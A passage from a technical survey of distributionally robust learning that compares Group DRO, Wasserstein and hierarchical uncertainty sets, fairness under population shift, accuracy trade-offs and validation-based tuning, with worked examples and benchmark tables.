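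Accuracy in the old setting is a poor substitute for such examples. Across 22 methods, each tried in many configurations, it predicted accuracy after the artificial age shift fairly well ($R^2 = 0.84$), but it was a much weaker predictor for the shift to Puerto Rico ($R^2 = 0.19$). The results of DRO methods also varied greatly between configurations, so a modeller who can validate only on old data may easily choose a bad one.

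Another way to look for a stable relationship is to predict an outcome only from its causes. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) tested causal methods on many tabular datasets and found no practical way to use them to improve performance in new settings. It concluded that the data probably violate the methods' assumption that an outcome depends on its direct causes in the same way everywhere.

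### Letting examples move inside their groups

Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, let the adversary change the groups as well as their proportions. Their uncertainty set is

$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{ \sum_g \beta_g Q_g \;:\; \beta_g \ge 0,\ \sum_g \beta_g = 1,\ W_\infty(Q_g, P_g) \le \epsilon_g \Big\}.$$

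$W_\infty$ is a version of the Wasserstein distance that measures the farthest any probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another. The method limits this distance to $\epsilon_g$ for each group $g$. When every $\epsilon_g = 0$, the distributions within groups cannot change, and the method is Group DRO.

Distance between raw pixels is a poor measure of how much two images differ in content, so Jo and colleagues measure distance between the network's internal representations $z(x)$, taken just before its last layer. They treat examples with different labels as infinitely far apart, which keeps labels fixed. The uncertainty set can therefore cover images from a new scanner, but not a change in how a disease is defined.

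Training minimises

$$\max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{P_g}\Big[ \sup_{\|z' - z(X)\| \le \epsilon_g} \mathcal{L}(z', Y) \Big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}(z', Y)$ is the loss when the last layer receives $z'$. This is an upper bound on the worst-case risk over the set, because some nearby representations may not correspond to any real image. Each step follows the Group DRO algorithm, but first moves the drawn example's representation by at most $\epsilon_g$ in the direction that raises the loss. The moved example then determines both the group's new weight and the update to the network.

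With two classes, the logistic loss and last-layer weights $w$, the adversary's best move lowers the margin by $\epsilon_g \|w\|$. If this product is 1, an example with a margin of 2 is treated as if its margin were 1, and its loss rises from 0.13 to 0.31. The network must therefore classify the examples with extra margin. Under the 0-1 loss, every example within $\epsilon_g$ of the decision boundary would count as an error. Two classifiers with the same error rates can then have different robust risks, so the objective does not reduce to Group DRO.

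Each group's radius is $\epsilon_g = \epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the group's size. On Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land get a radius about eight times that of the 3,498 landbirds on land. Giving smaller groups a larger radius makes sense if the main worry is that a small sample represents its group badly, but less so for a real change such as a new scanner, which would affect large groups just as much.

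### Tests with altered minority groups

Each group in a standard test set comes from the same source as in training, so these test sets cannot show whether this extra protection helps. Jo and colleagues changed the smallest or rarest group in three datasets. In CMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, they rotated the group's test images by 90 degrees. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl, such as mallards, in training and all seabirds, such as gulls, at test time. In CelebA, the blond men wore no glasses in training and all wore glasses at test time. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

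| Dataset | Original test: Group DRO | Original test: hierarchical | Altered: Group DRO | Altered: hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMNIST | 73.1 | 73.6 | 65.9 | 71.8 |
| Waterbirds | 90.6 | 90.8 | 91.7 | 93.7 |
| CelebA | 89.3 | 90.4 | 59.8 | 72.1 |

Group DRO's accuracy on CelebA fell by almost 30 points when the test group was blond men with glasses, which shows how much its guarantee depends on fixed groups. The hierarchical method recovered about 12 of these points. Few of CelebA's 1,749 blond men wear glasses, so the test group is small and the variation between runs understates the uncertainty. On CMNIST, the hierarchical method's gain of six points is smaller than the eight-point standard deviation of Group DRO's results.

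The Waterbirds results look odd because both methods did better on the altered test. Jo and colleagues trace this to three landbird species mislabeled as waterbirds in the original dataset. With correct labels and no shift, Group DRO scored 94.1% and the hierarchical method 95.1%, so the switch to seabirds lowered their scores by 2.4 and 1.4 points.

A single Wasserstein ball around all the training data, with the same latent distance, does not allow for a large change in group proportions. It did much worse than the hierarchical set on Waterbirds and CelebA at every radius tested, so both levels of the hierarchical set seem to matter on these benchmarks.

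These experimental gains don't show that the altered groups lie inside the set. Nobody measured whether a man with glasses is within $\epsilon_g$ of one without them, so no bound explains the gains. The radius also has no fixed meaning during training, because the network is still learning the space in which distance is measured. If the network multiplied every representation by ten and divided $w$ by ten, its predictions would stay the same, but a given radius would have only a tenth of the effect.

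If the radius $\epsilon$ is too large, the method becomes too pessimistic again. Once the adversary can push most examples across any boundary, the network does best by shrinking $w$ and predicting nearly the same thing for every example. To choose $\epsilon$, Jo and colleagues order each group's training examples along a line by similarity, hold out one end at a time, and keep the value with the best minority accuracy on the held-out ends. This prepares the model for differences already visible within the training groups, but the real change may be larger or of another kind.

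### Mixing the relationships between inputs and labels

*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* does allow $P(Y \mid X)$ to change. It estimates this relationship separately for each source of data, and the adversary may use any mixture

$$Q(Y \mid X) = \sum_k \beta_k P_k(Y \mid X)$$

whose weights stay near a chosen reference. The inputs may move within a small Wasserstein ball around unlabelled examples from the test setting.

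In a Group DRO mixture, a group has little influence on the labels of inputs that are rare in it. Here the weights $\beta_k$ are the same for every input, so one hospital's patients can appear with another hospital's pattern of diagnoses. The set still excludes patterns that no mixture of the sources can produce, so the adversary cannot choose labels freely.

If the data come from a single source, the method creates several by drawing random subsamples. Large subsamples will all show nearly the same relationship, so mixing them adds little protection. Small ones differ more, but much of the difference is due to chance, so the adversary may again be choosing among patterns of noise.

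### Changes in prompts and preferences

Jian and Yang use three levels, each with its own radius, for language models that learn from human preferences. The adversary can change the proportions of the groups, move each prompt's numerical representation a short distance, and reverse some of the preferences.

The third level allows for people changing their minds or giving wrong answers. Suppose the adversary may reverse any recorded preference with a probability of at most $\rho$. With margin $m$, the usual loss is $\varphi(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m})$. Reversing the preference changes the sign of the margin, and $\varphi(-m) = \varphi(m) + m$. The worst expected loss is therefore

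$$\varphi(m) + \rho \max\{m, 0\}.$$

Ordinary training always gains from a larger margin, but this loss has its minimum at

$$m^* = \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho} \quad \text{for } 0 < \rho < \tfrac12, \qquad m^* = 0 \quad \text{for } \rho \ge \tfrac12.$$

The best margin is 4.6 for $\rho = 0.01$, 2.2 for $\rho = 0.1$ and 0.4 for $\rho = 0.4$. For a single pair of responses, the adversary can make the model less confident but can never make it favour the rejected response. Free reweighting has much the same effect on a classifier with unlimited data. At $\rho = \frac12$ the margin is 0, so the two responses keep the relative probabilities they had before training and the model learns nothing from the pair. Jian and Yang use much smaller values of $\rho$, at most 0.05, in their tests on general benchmarks.

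They also simulated a shift at each level and all three shifts together. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

| Protection in training | Groups shift | Prompts shift | Preferences shift | All three shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 76.4 |
| Groups only | 76.8 | 78.3 | 79.2 | 76.1 |
| Prompts only | 80.4 | 81.1 | 83.0 | 79.7 |
| Preferences only | 78.0 | 79.8 | 80.0 | 76.1 |
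| All three | 81.7 | 82.6 | 82.3 | 79.9 |

Most of the benefit comes from moving the prompts. Moving them helped more against changed preferences than the protection designed for that change, and using all three levels added only 0.3 points when everything shifted. Jian and Yang see the levels as complementary, but small movements of the representations may simply be a good general regulariser.

The three-level set is more cautious than its separate radii suggest, because the adversary can use all three in full at once. A modeller who picks each radius to cover a bad but plausible change at that level prepares for all three changes happening together, and that combination may be very unlikely.

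### Shifts that a set includes or leaves out

In *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) treat a predictor as fair if its behaviour stays stable when the make-up of the population changes. They compare this idea with DRO and raise one objection to divergence balls and another to Group DRO.

A KL ball around the training distribution has to be large to contain realistic demographic changes. If a group makes up half of the training data and between 10% and 90% of the test data, the radius must be at least 0.37. If the group makes up 20% of the training data instead, the minimum rises to 1.15. Balls this large also contain distributions in which the inputs and labels inside each group change in ways unrelated to demographics.

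A classifier like B, which misclassifies 6% of each group, has a worst-case risk over all reweightings of about 35% at a radius of 0.37 and 63% at 1.15. The objection does not apply to the structural set of Hu and colleagues, where the worst-case risk stays at 6%.

The objection to Group DRO is that it leaves out some relevant shifts. Suppose half of all loan applicants are women, and half of the men and half of the women repay. Later, women make up 80% of those who repay but still only half of those who default. If the groups are men and women, no mixture of them produces this change, because raising the share of women to 80% among those who repay also raises it to 80% among those who default. Taturyan and colleagues conclude that such shifts have no natural counterpart in Group DRO.

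This limitation comes from the choice of groups. With four groups, one for each combination of gender and repayment, the shift is an ordinary mixture of 40% women who repay, 10% men who repay, 25% women who default, and 25% men who default. Sagawa and colleagues already defined groups by label and attribute in this way. The drawback is that the set now also includes test populations in which everyone defaults.

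A modeller who expects the share of each label to stay the same can exclude those populations. Write $R_{y,a}$ for the risk on people with label $y$ and attribute $a$. The adversary then picks the worst attribute separately for each label, and the objective becomes

$$\sum_y P(y) \max_a R_{y,a}.$$

This is never higher than the worst-group risk over the four groups, and it covers the change in the loan example. Adding groups and then restricting their proportions can therefore bring a relevant shift into a set without allowing arbitrary reweighting.

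Taturyan and colleagues instead control how often the model predicts a positive outcome. If it does so for 80% of one group and 40% of the other, the overall rate falls from 80% to 40% as the second group grows from nothing to the whole population. The overall rate stays stable only if the two group rates are equal. A model that gives everyone the same answer is perfectly stable but useless. On the COMPAS data, the fairest version of one DRO-based comparison method was such a model.

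Taturyan and colleagues also tested their method on US states held out from training. Its rate of positive predictions stayed closer to the target than the other methods' rates did, but still varied somewhat with the states' group proportions. They note that this variation is consistent with the states differing in more than those proportions.

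## The cost in accuracy on the training distribution

Protecting a model against more test distributions often makes it less accurate when the data do not shift. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, group reweighting lowered average accuracy on census data by 3.4 percentage points. Group DRO lowered it by 1.4 to 3.5 points in experiments by Sagawa and colleagues. Such a loss may reflect a real conflict between groups, which no amount of data would remove, or only limited data and imperfect training.

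### When groups conflict

Suppose that one available model, $\theta_0$, has the lowest risk in every group. Then for any other model $\theta$ and any group shares $q_g$,

$$\sum_g q_g R_g(\theta_0) \le \sum_g q_g R_g(\theta).$$

So $\theta_0$ is the best model for the training distribution and every other mixture, and it also has the lowest worst-group risk. In this case, with unlimited data, robustness does not require giving up accuracy on the training distribution. Group DRO could still return a less accurate model with the same worst-group risk, but the modeller can break such ties by choosing the model with the lowest average risk.

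A model that is best in every group exists if the best prediction for each input is the same in every group and the model class is rich enough to make all of these predictions. Waterbirds comes close to meeting these conditions, because a photograph normally shows which kind of bird it contains, whatever the background. A perfect classifier would therefore be best in all four groups, so the 3.5 points that Group DRO lost on Waterbirds must come mostly from the small dataset, the network and the training procedure.

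Groups conflict if fitting them requires different predictions for the same input, as when the same symptoms usually mean illness at one clinic but not at another. They also conflict if the model is too simple to fit them all. Suppose the target is $x^2$, every input is 1 in the first group and 2 in the second, and the model can only predict $\theta x$. Fitting the first group requires $\theta = 1$ and fitting the second requires $\theta = 2$, although a model with a squared term would fit both.

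Even a conflict doesn't always reduce accuracy on the training distribution. If the ordinary solution has the same risk in every group, no model can have a lower worst-group risk, because a model's worst-group risk is never below its average risk and the ordinary solution already has the lowest average risk.

### Two overlapping classes

Let the groups be two classes whose inputs follow normal distributions with variance 1. The mean is −1 for the negative class and +1 for the positive class, and positives make up 10% of the training data. The model labels an input positive if it lies above a threshold $t$. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution function, the error rate is $\Phi(t-1)$ on positives and $\Phi(-t-1)$ on negatives. If positives make up a share $s$ of the data, the overall error rate is lowest at

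$$t = \tfrac12 \log\frac{1-s}{s},$$

where an input is equally likely to come from either class.

For the training data, this gives a threshold of 1.10. The average error is 7.0%, but the model misclassifies 53.9% of the positives. Group DRO gives a threshold of 0. The error rate is then 15.9% on each class, more than double the previous average.

Suppose the modeller knows that positives will never exceed 30% of the data. At any threshold above 0, positives have the higher error rate, so the adversary raises their share to 30%. The best threshold for that share is 0.42, which has an error rate of 9.8% on the training distribution and 13.9% in the worst case. In the same worst case, the training-optimal threshold has an error rate of 17.4%, and a threshold of 0 has an error rate of 15.9%.

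The table shows how the solution changes as the set grows. In the column for $\alpha$, a group that makes up a fraction $p$ of the training data can have a share of at most $p/\alpha$, as in topic CVaR.

| Largest share of positives | Pearson radius $\delta$ | $\alpha$ | Threshold | Error on training distribution | Error on positives | Worst-case error | Worst-case error of threshold 1.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
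| 10% | 0 | 1 | 1.10 | 7.0% | 53.9% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 20% | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 7.9% | 37.9% | 11.2% | 12.2% |
| 30% | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 9.8% | 28.2% | 13.9% | 17.4% |
| 40% | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 12.4% | 21.3% | 15.4% | 22.6% |
| 50% | 1.78 | 0.20 | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 27.9% |

The first increases in the limit add little training error for the protection they give. Raising the limit from 10% to 20% adds less than one point to the training error and removes 16 points from the error on positives, whereas raising it from 40% to 50% adds more than three points and removes only about five. This is because the average error has zero slope at the training-optimal threshold, so a small move from there raises it only in proportion to the square of the move, while the error on positives falls in direct proportion to the move. Raising the limit beyond 50% changes nothing, because the two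 error rates are already equal and the adversary cannot increase the error by shifting the proportions further.

The protection helps only if the test data contain enough positives. The threshold of 0.42 does better than the training-optimal one only when positives make up more than about 19% of the test data, and a threshold of 0 does better than 0.42 only when they make up more than about 40%.

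The conflict in this example comes from the overlap between the classes. If the means were −3 and +3, the training-optimal threshold would have an average error of about 0.08% and a threshold of 0 would have 0.13%, so full protection would barely reduce average accuracy.

### Moving gradually from ordinary to robust training

Tsang and Shehadeh, in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, give a general way to move along such a frontier. They start from any uncertainty set $\mathcal{Q}$ and mix each of its members with the training distribution $p$:

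$$\mathcal{Q}_\nu = \{(1-\nu)\,p + \nu Q : Q \in \mathcal{Q}\}, \qquad 0 \le \nu \le 1.$$

The worst-case risk is then $(1-\nu)$ times the ordinary risk plus $\nu$ times the worst-case risk over $\mathcal{Q}$. If $\mathcal{Q}$ is the set of all mixtures of the groups, the objective is a weighted sum of the average risk and the worst-group risk. In the two-class example, $\nu = 2/9$ lets the share of positives rise to 30%.

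As $\nu$ grows, the solution's average risk never falls and its worst-case risk over $\mathcal{Q}$ never rises. If the solution for a larger $\nu$ had a higher worst-case risk, it would need a lower average risk to compensate. But then it would also have been the better choice at the smaller $\nu$, where the average counts for more. This argument assumes exact minimisers, so a neural network's accuracy may change less regularly. It also applies only to training risks, not to risks on new data.

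Tsang and Shehadeh prove that each $\mathcal{Q}_\nu$ contains the smaller ones exactly when $\mathcal{Q}$ is star-shaped around the training distribution, meaning that it contains every mixture of the training distribution with one of its own members. Divergence balls and sets of group mixtures satisfy this condition.

### What limited data adds

Giving a rare group more weight makes the objective noisier, because the model then relies more heavily on fewer examples. Suppose individual losses have the same variance in every group. A reweighted average over $N$ examples is then only as precise as an ordinary average over

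$$\frac{N}{1 + D}$$

examples, where $D$ is the Pearson divergence between the new group proportions and the old ones. Balancing the two classes in the example has a divergence of 1.78, so 1,000 examples are worth about 360. A Pearson radius of 0.5 can reduce the effective number by at most a third.

*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) analyses this kind of accuracy loss for linear regression with two groups that must share one model. In the United States, for example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act is commonly interpreted as forbidding lenders to use a separate model for each race or sex.

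Let $\beta_r$ and $\beta_b$ be the best coefficients for the two groups, and let $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_b$ be the matrices of average products of their features. If errors in the red group have weight $\lambda$ and errors in the blue group $1-\lambda$, the best shared coefficients are

$$\beta_\lambda = \big(\lambda\Sigma_r + (1-\lambda)\Sigma_b\big)^{-1}\big(\lambda\Sigma_r\beta_r + (1-\lambda)\Sigma_b\beta_b\big).$$

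Suppose a single feature has an average square of 1 in both groups, with $\beta_r = 2$ and $\beta_b = 0$. If 90% of the population is red, ordinary training gives a coefficient of 1.8. The squared error then exceeds each group's minimum by 0.04 for red and 3.24 for blue, or 0.36 on average across the population. If the noise is equal in both groups, Group DRO gives a coefficient of 1, and the excess is 1 for each group. The worst-group error therefore falls by 2.24, while the average error rises by 0.64.

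Unequal noise can make this trade-off much worse. If the noise variance is 5 higher in the blue group, that group has higher error than the other even at its own best coefficient, 0. Group DRO then picks that coefficient, and the average excess rises to 3.6. Fallah and colleagues call such cases *group-skewed*. In the *group-balanced* case, where each group has lower error than the other under its own best predictor, varying $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 produces every point on the frontier.

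With a finite sample, the learner's estimate of $\beta_\lambda$ will be slightly off. Suppose both groups have equal weight, so that $\beta_\lambda = 1$, and the estimate is 1.1. The red group's error falls by 0.19 and the blue group's rises by 0.21, but the weighted error rises by only 0.01. A small increase in the weighted error can therefore accompany a much larger transfer of error from one group to the other. No estimate can give both groups a lower error than $\beta_\lambda$ does, because $\beta_\lambda$ minimises the weighted error.

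If the features have about the same scale in both groups, the expected rise in the weighted error is, up to constant factors,

$$d\left(\frac{\lambda^2\sigma_r^2}{n_r} + \frac{(1-\lambda)^2\sigma_b^2}{n_b}\right) + d\,\lambda^2(1-\lambda)^2\left(\frac1{n_r} + \frac1{n_b}\right)\lVert\beta_r - \beta_b\rVert^2,$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ are the noise variances, and $n_r$ and $n_b$ are the numbers of examples. The first part comes from noise in the outcomes. The part with $\lVert\beta_r - \beta_b\rVert^2$ comes from having to estimate $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_b$, which determine how to average the two groups' coefficients. It grows as the groups' needs diverge, so limited data does the most damage where the groups already conflict most.

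Knowing $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_b$ removes this part. A lender might estimate them well from many applications, even if only a few applicants have received loans and so have a repayment record. Fallah and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions about the features and with enough data, no method can improve on the overall rate by more than a constant factor.

### Deciding which data to collect

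The same bounds suggest how to divide a fixed data budget between the groups. To reduce the error from noisy outcomes, the planner should choose

$$\frac{n_r}{n_b} = \frac{\lambda\,\sigma_r}{(1-\lambda)\,\sigma_b},$$

again with features of equal scale. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and equal noise, that means nine red examples for every blue one. To reduce the error from estimating the feature matrices, the planner should collect equal numbers. Very different groups therefore call for more even sampling, even if the planner cares mainly about one of them.

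In this analysis, the number of examples and the weight $\lambda$ are separate choices. In ordinary training, however, every example counts equally, so collecting more data from a group also gives its errors more weight.

In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ignore sampling error and study which training proportions lead to a good classifier. In their model, each input has two normally distributed features, one indicating the label and the other indicating an attribute, such as the background of a picture. A linear classifier learns from a mixture of the four groups, and they measure its test performance by *adjusted accuracy*, the unweighted average of its accuracy on each group.

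When both features were equally informative, training on balanced groups gave an adjusted accuracy of 0.921. Pan and colleagues computed the score for $49^3$ mixtures, and the best tenth all scored at least 0.918. Perfect balance is therefore unnecessary if a difference of 0.003 doesn't matter. In their idealised model, no mixture can score higher than the balanced one, because the balanced training data have the same distribution as the test data, but mixtures close to balance score almost as high.

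Accuracy on the worst group is more sensitive than the average. In the same model, if the attribute matches the label in about 64% of the examples of each class, the groups make up roughly 32%, 32%, 18% and 18% of the data. Adjusted accuracy is still 0.918, but accuracy is 0.939 in the two large groups and 0.897 in the two small ones. Worst-group accuracy is 2.4 points lower than with balanced training, a drop eight times as large as the drop in the average.

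Pan and colleagues also derive the gradient of adjusted accuracy with respect to the training proportions, which shows what change in the proportions would help most. From many starting mixtures, this direction differs from the direct route to balance. On image and text data, following the gradient worked better than taking the direct route for some starting mixtures. The calculation needs an estimate of how well each feature separates the groups, but no trial training runs. It doesn't account for the cost of collecting examples, so following the gradient may not be the best use of a budget if examples from one group are much more expensive.

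### What "average accuracy" measures

Benchmark results can obscure how much accuracy robust training loses on the training distribution, because papers define average accuracy differently. Jo and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training data, so their average measures accuracy on the training distribution. *Controllable Prompt Tuning For Balancing Group Distributional Robustness* (2024) notes that large groups dominate this figure and therefore adds an unweighted average over groups. Kim and colleagues define mean accuracy as an unweighted average.

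The average error weighted by training shares and the unweighted average can move in opposite directions. When the threshold in the two-class example falls from 1.10 to 0, the weighted average rises from 7.0% to 15.9%, but the unweighted average falls from 27.9% to 15.9%. An improvement in the unweighted average is therefore no evidence that robustness came without a loss of accuracy on the training distribution.

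Results on shifted test data have the same limitation, because a robust method can raise average accuracy on such data and still be less accurate on data like the training data. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports that its method did not compromise average accuracy. After a shift in education levels in the Adult census data, the method had the highest average accuracy of those compared, 71.5%, and the highest worst-group accuracy, 61.3%.

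In *Change is Hard*, Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets. Models with higher worst-group accuracy also had higher adjusted accuracy, but tended to have lower *worst-case precision*, which is the lowest precision over all classes. Precision for a class is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct.

The two-class example shows how this can happen. At the training-optimal threshold, 74% of the inputs labelled positive are positive. This figure falls to 51% at a threshold of 0.42 and to 37% at 0. If the positives are patients with a disease, the robust model misses fewer of them, but most of the people it flags don't have the disease. Yang and colleagues warn about this problem in medical diagnosis in particular.

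### What the gains have been

The loss in average accuracy is worth accepting only if the worst group gains, and whether it does depends on the type of shift. Yang and colleagues retrained the final classifier of each network on balanced data. Worst-group accuracy rose by an average of 8.1 points on datasets with spurious correlations and 11.9 points on datasets with unbalanced classes. It did not rise where some attributes were rare, and it fell by 0.4 points where the test data contained attributes absent from training.

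Another comparison used no group labels, so Group DRO had to treat the classes as groups. Average worst-group accuracy over the 12 datasets was 59.9% for ordinary training, 57.8% for CVaR over single examples, 64.3% for sampling the classes equally often and 64.5% for Group DRO. On this evidence, most of the benefit came from balancing the classes, and Group DRO's adversarial reweighting added almost nothing.

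Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, had reached a similar conclusion with known groups. They tried drawing groups equally often and also *subsampling*, which discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest. For each method and dataset, they ran 50 combinations of settings five times each and kept the combination with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent. The last column shows how much the average fell when they chose the settings by average validation accuracy instead.

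| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Change without validation groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | −15.6 |
| Balanced sampling | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | −17.2 |
| Subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | −10.4 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 | −14.9 |

Subsampling keeps only 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds and about 3% of those in CelebA. It still nearly matched Group DRO on average and was about seven times faster to train. Such small samples were probably enough because the networks had already learned useful features in pretraining. Group DRO had a clear advantage only on MultiNLI.

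Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 79.7% on CelebA, whereas Sagawa and colleagues had reported 47.8% for their tuned version. Choosing the learning rate, regularisation and stopping point by worst-group accuracy can therefore protect a minority without changing the loss. This choice may itself lower average accuracy, which the table does not show.

Reweighting may have little effect on accuracy when groups need similar predictions. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) varied the share of one sex in the Adult data and of one race in the COMPAS data between training and testing. When the share was 30% in training and 50% in testing, full reweighting raised test accuracy from 82.9% to 83.1% on Adult and from 66.1% to 66.5% on COMPAS. Partial reweighting, with the amount chosen by cross-validation, gave 83.1% and 66.6%. These differences are about as large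 as the variation between runs.

The same experiments tested a penalty that pushes the model to predict a high income equally often for men and women. With the penalty, accuracy on Adult fell by about four points, to about 79%, whether or not the examples were reweighted. The loss came from enforcing this definition of fairness, not from making the model robust to changing proportions.

### A comparison of set shapes in pension planning

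The shape of the uncertainty set matters as well as its size. Ghahtarani, Saif and Ghasemi (2026) compared three shapes in *Comparing Mixture, Box, and Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, using data from the Canada Pension Plan. The task is to choose investments and a contribution rate, the share of wages that members pay in. The goal is the lowest rate that keeps the plan's *funding ratio*, its assets divided by the present value of its obligations, above a required level.

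They divided past market conditions into four regimes, from steady growth to a volatile, falling market. The *mixture set* contains all mixtures of four sets of regime probabilities, three taken from past decades and one with equal probabilities. As in Group DRO, the worst case is always one of these four sets of probabilities. The *box set* lets each regime's probability vary within its own interval, as long as the probabilities add up to 1. The Wasserstein set also allows returns that did not occur in the original scenarios.

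The table shows each method's contribution rate for a required ratio of 1.05 and the funding ratio over 11 periods of simulated test data.

| Uncertainty set | Contribution rate | Mean funding ratio | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary optimisation) | 3.4% | 0.866 | 0.102 |
| Mixture | 5.4% | 0.976 | 0.077 |
| Box | 6.4% | 1.012 | 0.034 |
| Wasserstein | 6.1% | 1.048 | 0.039 |

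All three robust plans did better than the ordinary one, but they required much higher contributions from members. The Wasserstein plan had a higher funding ratio than the box plan at a slightly lower contribution rate. This is the best evidence here that the shape of the uncertainty set matters apart from cost. None of the plans reached the required funding ratio of 1.05 on average.

The comparison doesn't show that mixture sets are a bad choice in general, because nobody matched the three sets for size. A larger mixture set might have done as well as the others. The published probabilities for one past decade add up to only 86%, which would understate returns if the calculations used them as printed. The test data came from a simulation, so the ranking might differ in a real market.

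### Choosing the size from past shifts

An uncertainty set that is too large worsens performance even if no shift occurs. In topic CVaR, for example, an overly cautious $\alpha$ raised perplexity by about 2 points when the training and test data came from the same source. The modeller therefore needs some reason for the size they choose.

Past data can supply one. Suppose a group makes up a share $p$ of the training data and should be able to grow to a share $s$. The matching parameters are

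$$\delta = \frac{(s-p)^2}{p(1-p)}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{p}{s}, \qquad \nu = \frac{s-p}{1-p}$$

for the Pearson ball, the cap on group shares and the mixture with the training distribution. A rise from 10% to 30% gives 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22.

Ghahtarani and colleagues took the sizes of their sets from the regime shares in past decades. The volatile falling market made up 10%, 11% and 6% of the three decades, but the case with equal probabilities raises its share to 25%, more than twice the highest on record. This is cautious, though such a short record gives some reason for caution. If decades are statistically interchangeable, the next one has a 1 in 4 chance of having a larger share of volatile falling markets than any of the past three. With a record of 19 decades, the chance of exceeding all of them would be 1 in 20.

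### Choosing the size on validation data

If the validation set has group labels, the modeller can compare several sizes of the uncertainty set, but someone still has to decide which measure to maximise.

Measured worst-group accuracy can be unreliable when groups are small. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time in each of 64 groups, and the validation set has 25 examples per group. The measured accuracy of the worst group will typically be about 60% by chance. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), a benchmark of image datasets with varying numbers of groups, found that average accuracy over the three worst groups was a better criterion for choosing a model when there were many groups. In its tests, this criterion led to better results for the worst groups on every dataset except one of dog pictures.

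Trying many settings also takes a lot of computation. With four groups, a separate Wasserstein radius for each and a limit on the group weights, five candidate values per parameter would require 3,125 training runs. Shen and colleagues avoid the grid by solving two nested problems:

1. The inner problem trains the network's last layer on the training data, against an adversary with the current radii and limit on the group weights.
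2. The outer problem adjusts the radii, the limit and the rest of the network to lower the worst-group loss on the validation data.

Keeping the last layer an exact solution of the inner problem at every step is difficult. Shen and colleagues therefore measure how far the last layer and the adversary's weights are from a solution, add this gap to the outer objective as a penalty, and train everything together. They prove that the result generalises about as well as an exhaustive grid search. Unlike a grid search, the method can also find values between the candidates.

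The validation data now help to fit most of the network, not just a few settings, so the final validation loss is likely to be too low. An unbiased estimate needs additional labelled data from every group.

### Tuning assumes knowledge of the shift

Tuning on the worst validation group assumes something about the test data. In the two-class example, choosing the threshold by average validation accuracy gives 1.10, and choosing it by worst-group accuracy gives 0. Getting 0.42 requires evaluating accuracy with 30% positives. The validation data are the same each time, so the choice of measure determines how large a shift the model is tuned for.

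The modeller must also know which groups matter, even for a method like that of Wang and colleagues, which needs group labels only on validation data. Results from Idrissi and colleagues suggest that these validation labels can be more useful than labels in the training data. Ordinary training had an average worst-group accuracy of 73.5% with validation labels, while Group DRO fell to 65.6% without them, even though it still used group labels in training.

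Class labels can sometimes replace the missing group labels. Yang and colleagues compared rules for when to stop training with the best possible stopping point for the worst group. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 10.2 points on average, while stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy lowered it by only 2.4. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays with very unbalanced classes, the losses were 30.9 and 0.4 points. On CelebA, however, even the worst-class rule led to a loss of 5.0 points, probably because accuracy on all blond people is a poor measure of accuracy on the few blond men.

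Tuning on validation groups can still be legitimate despite this objection, because naming a group requires less knowledge than predicting its share. A hospital may have good reason to worry about older patients without knowing how many it will treat next year. But a fair comparison has to give ordinary training the same validation labels. When Idrissi and colleagues did this in their experiments, Group DRO had an average advantage of 7 points, and balanced sampling achieved about 5 of those points without an adversary.
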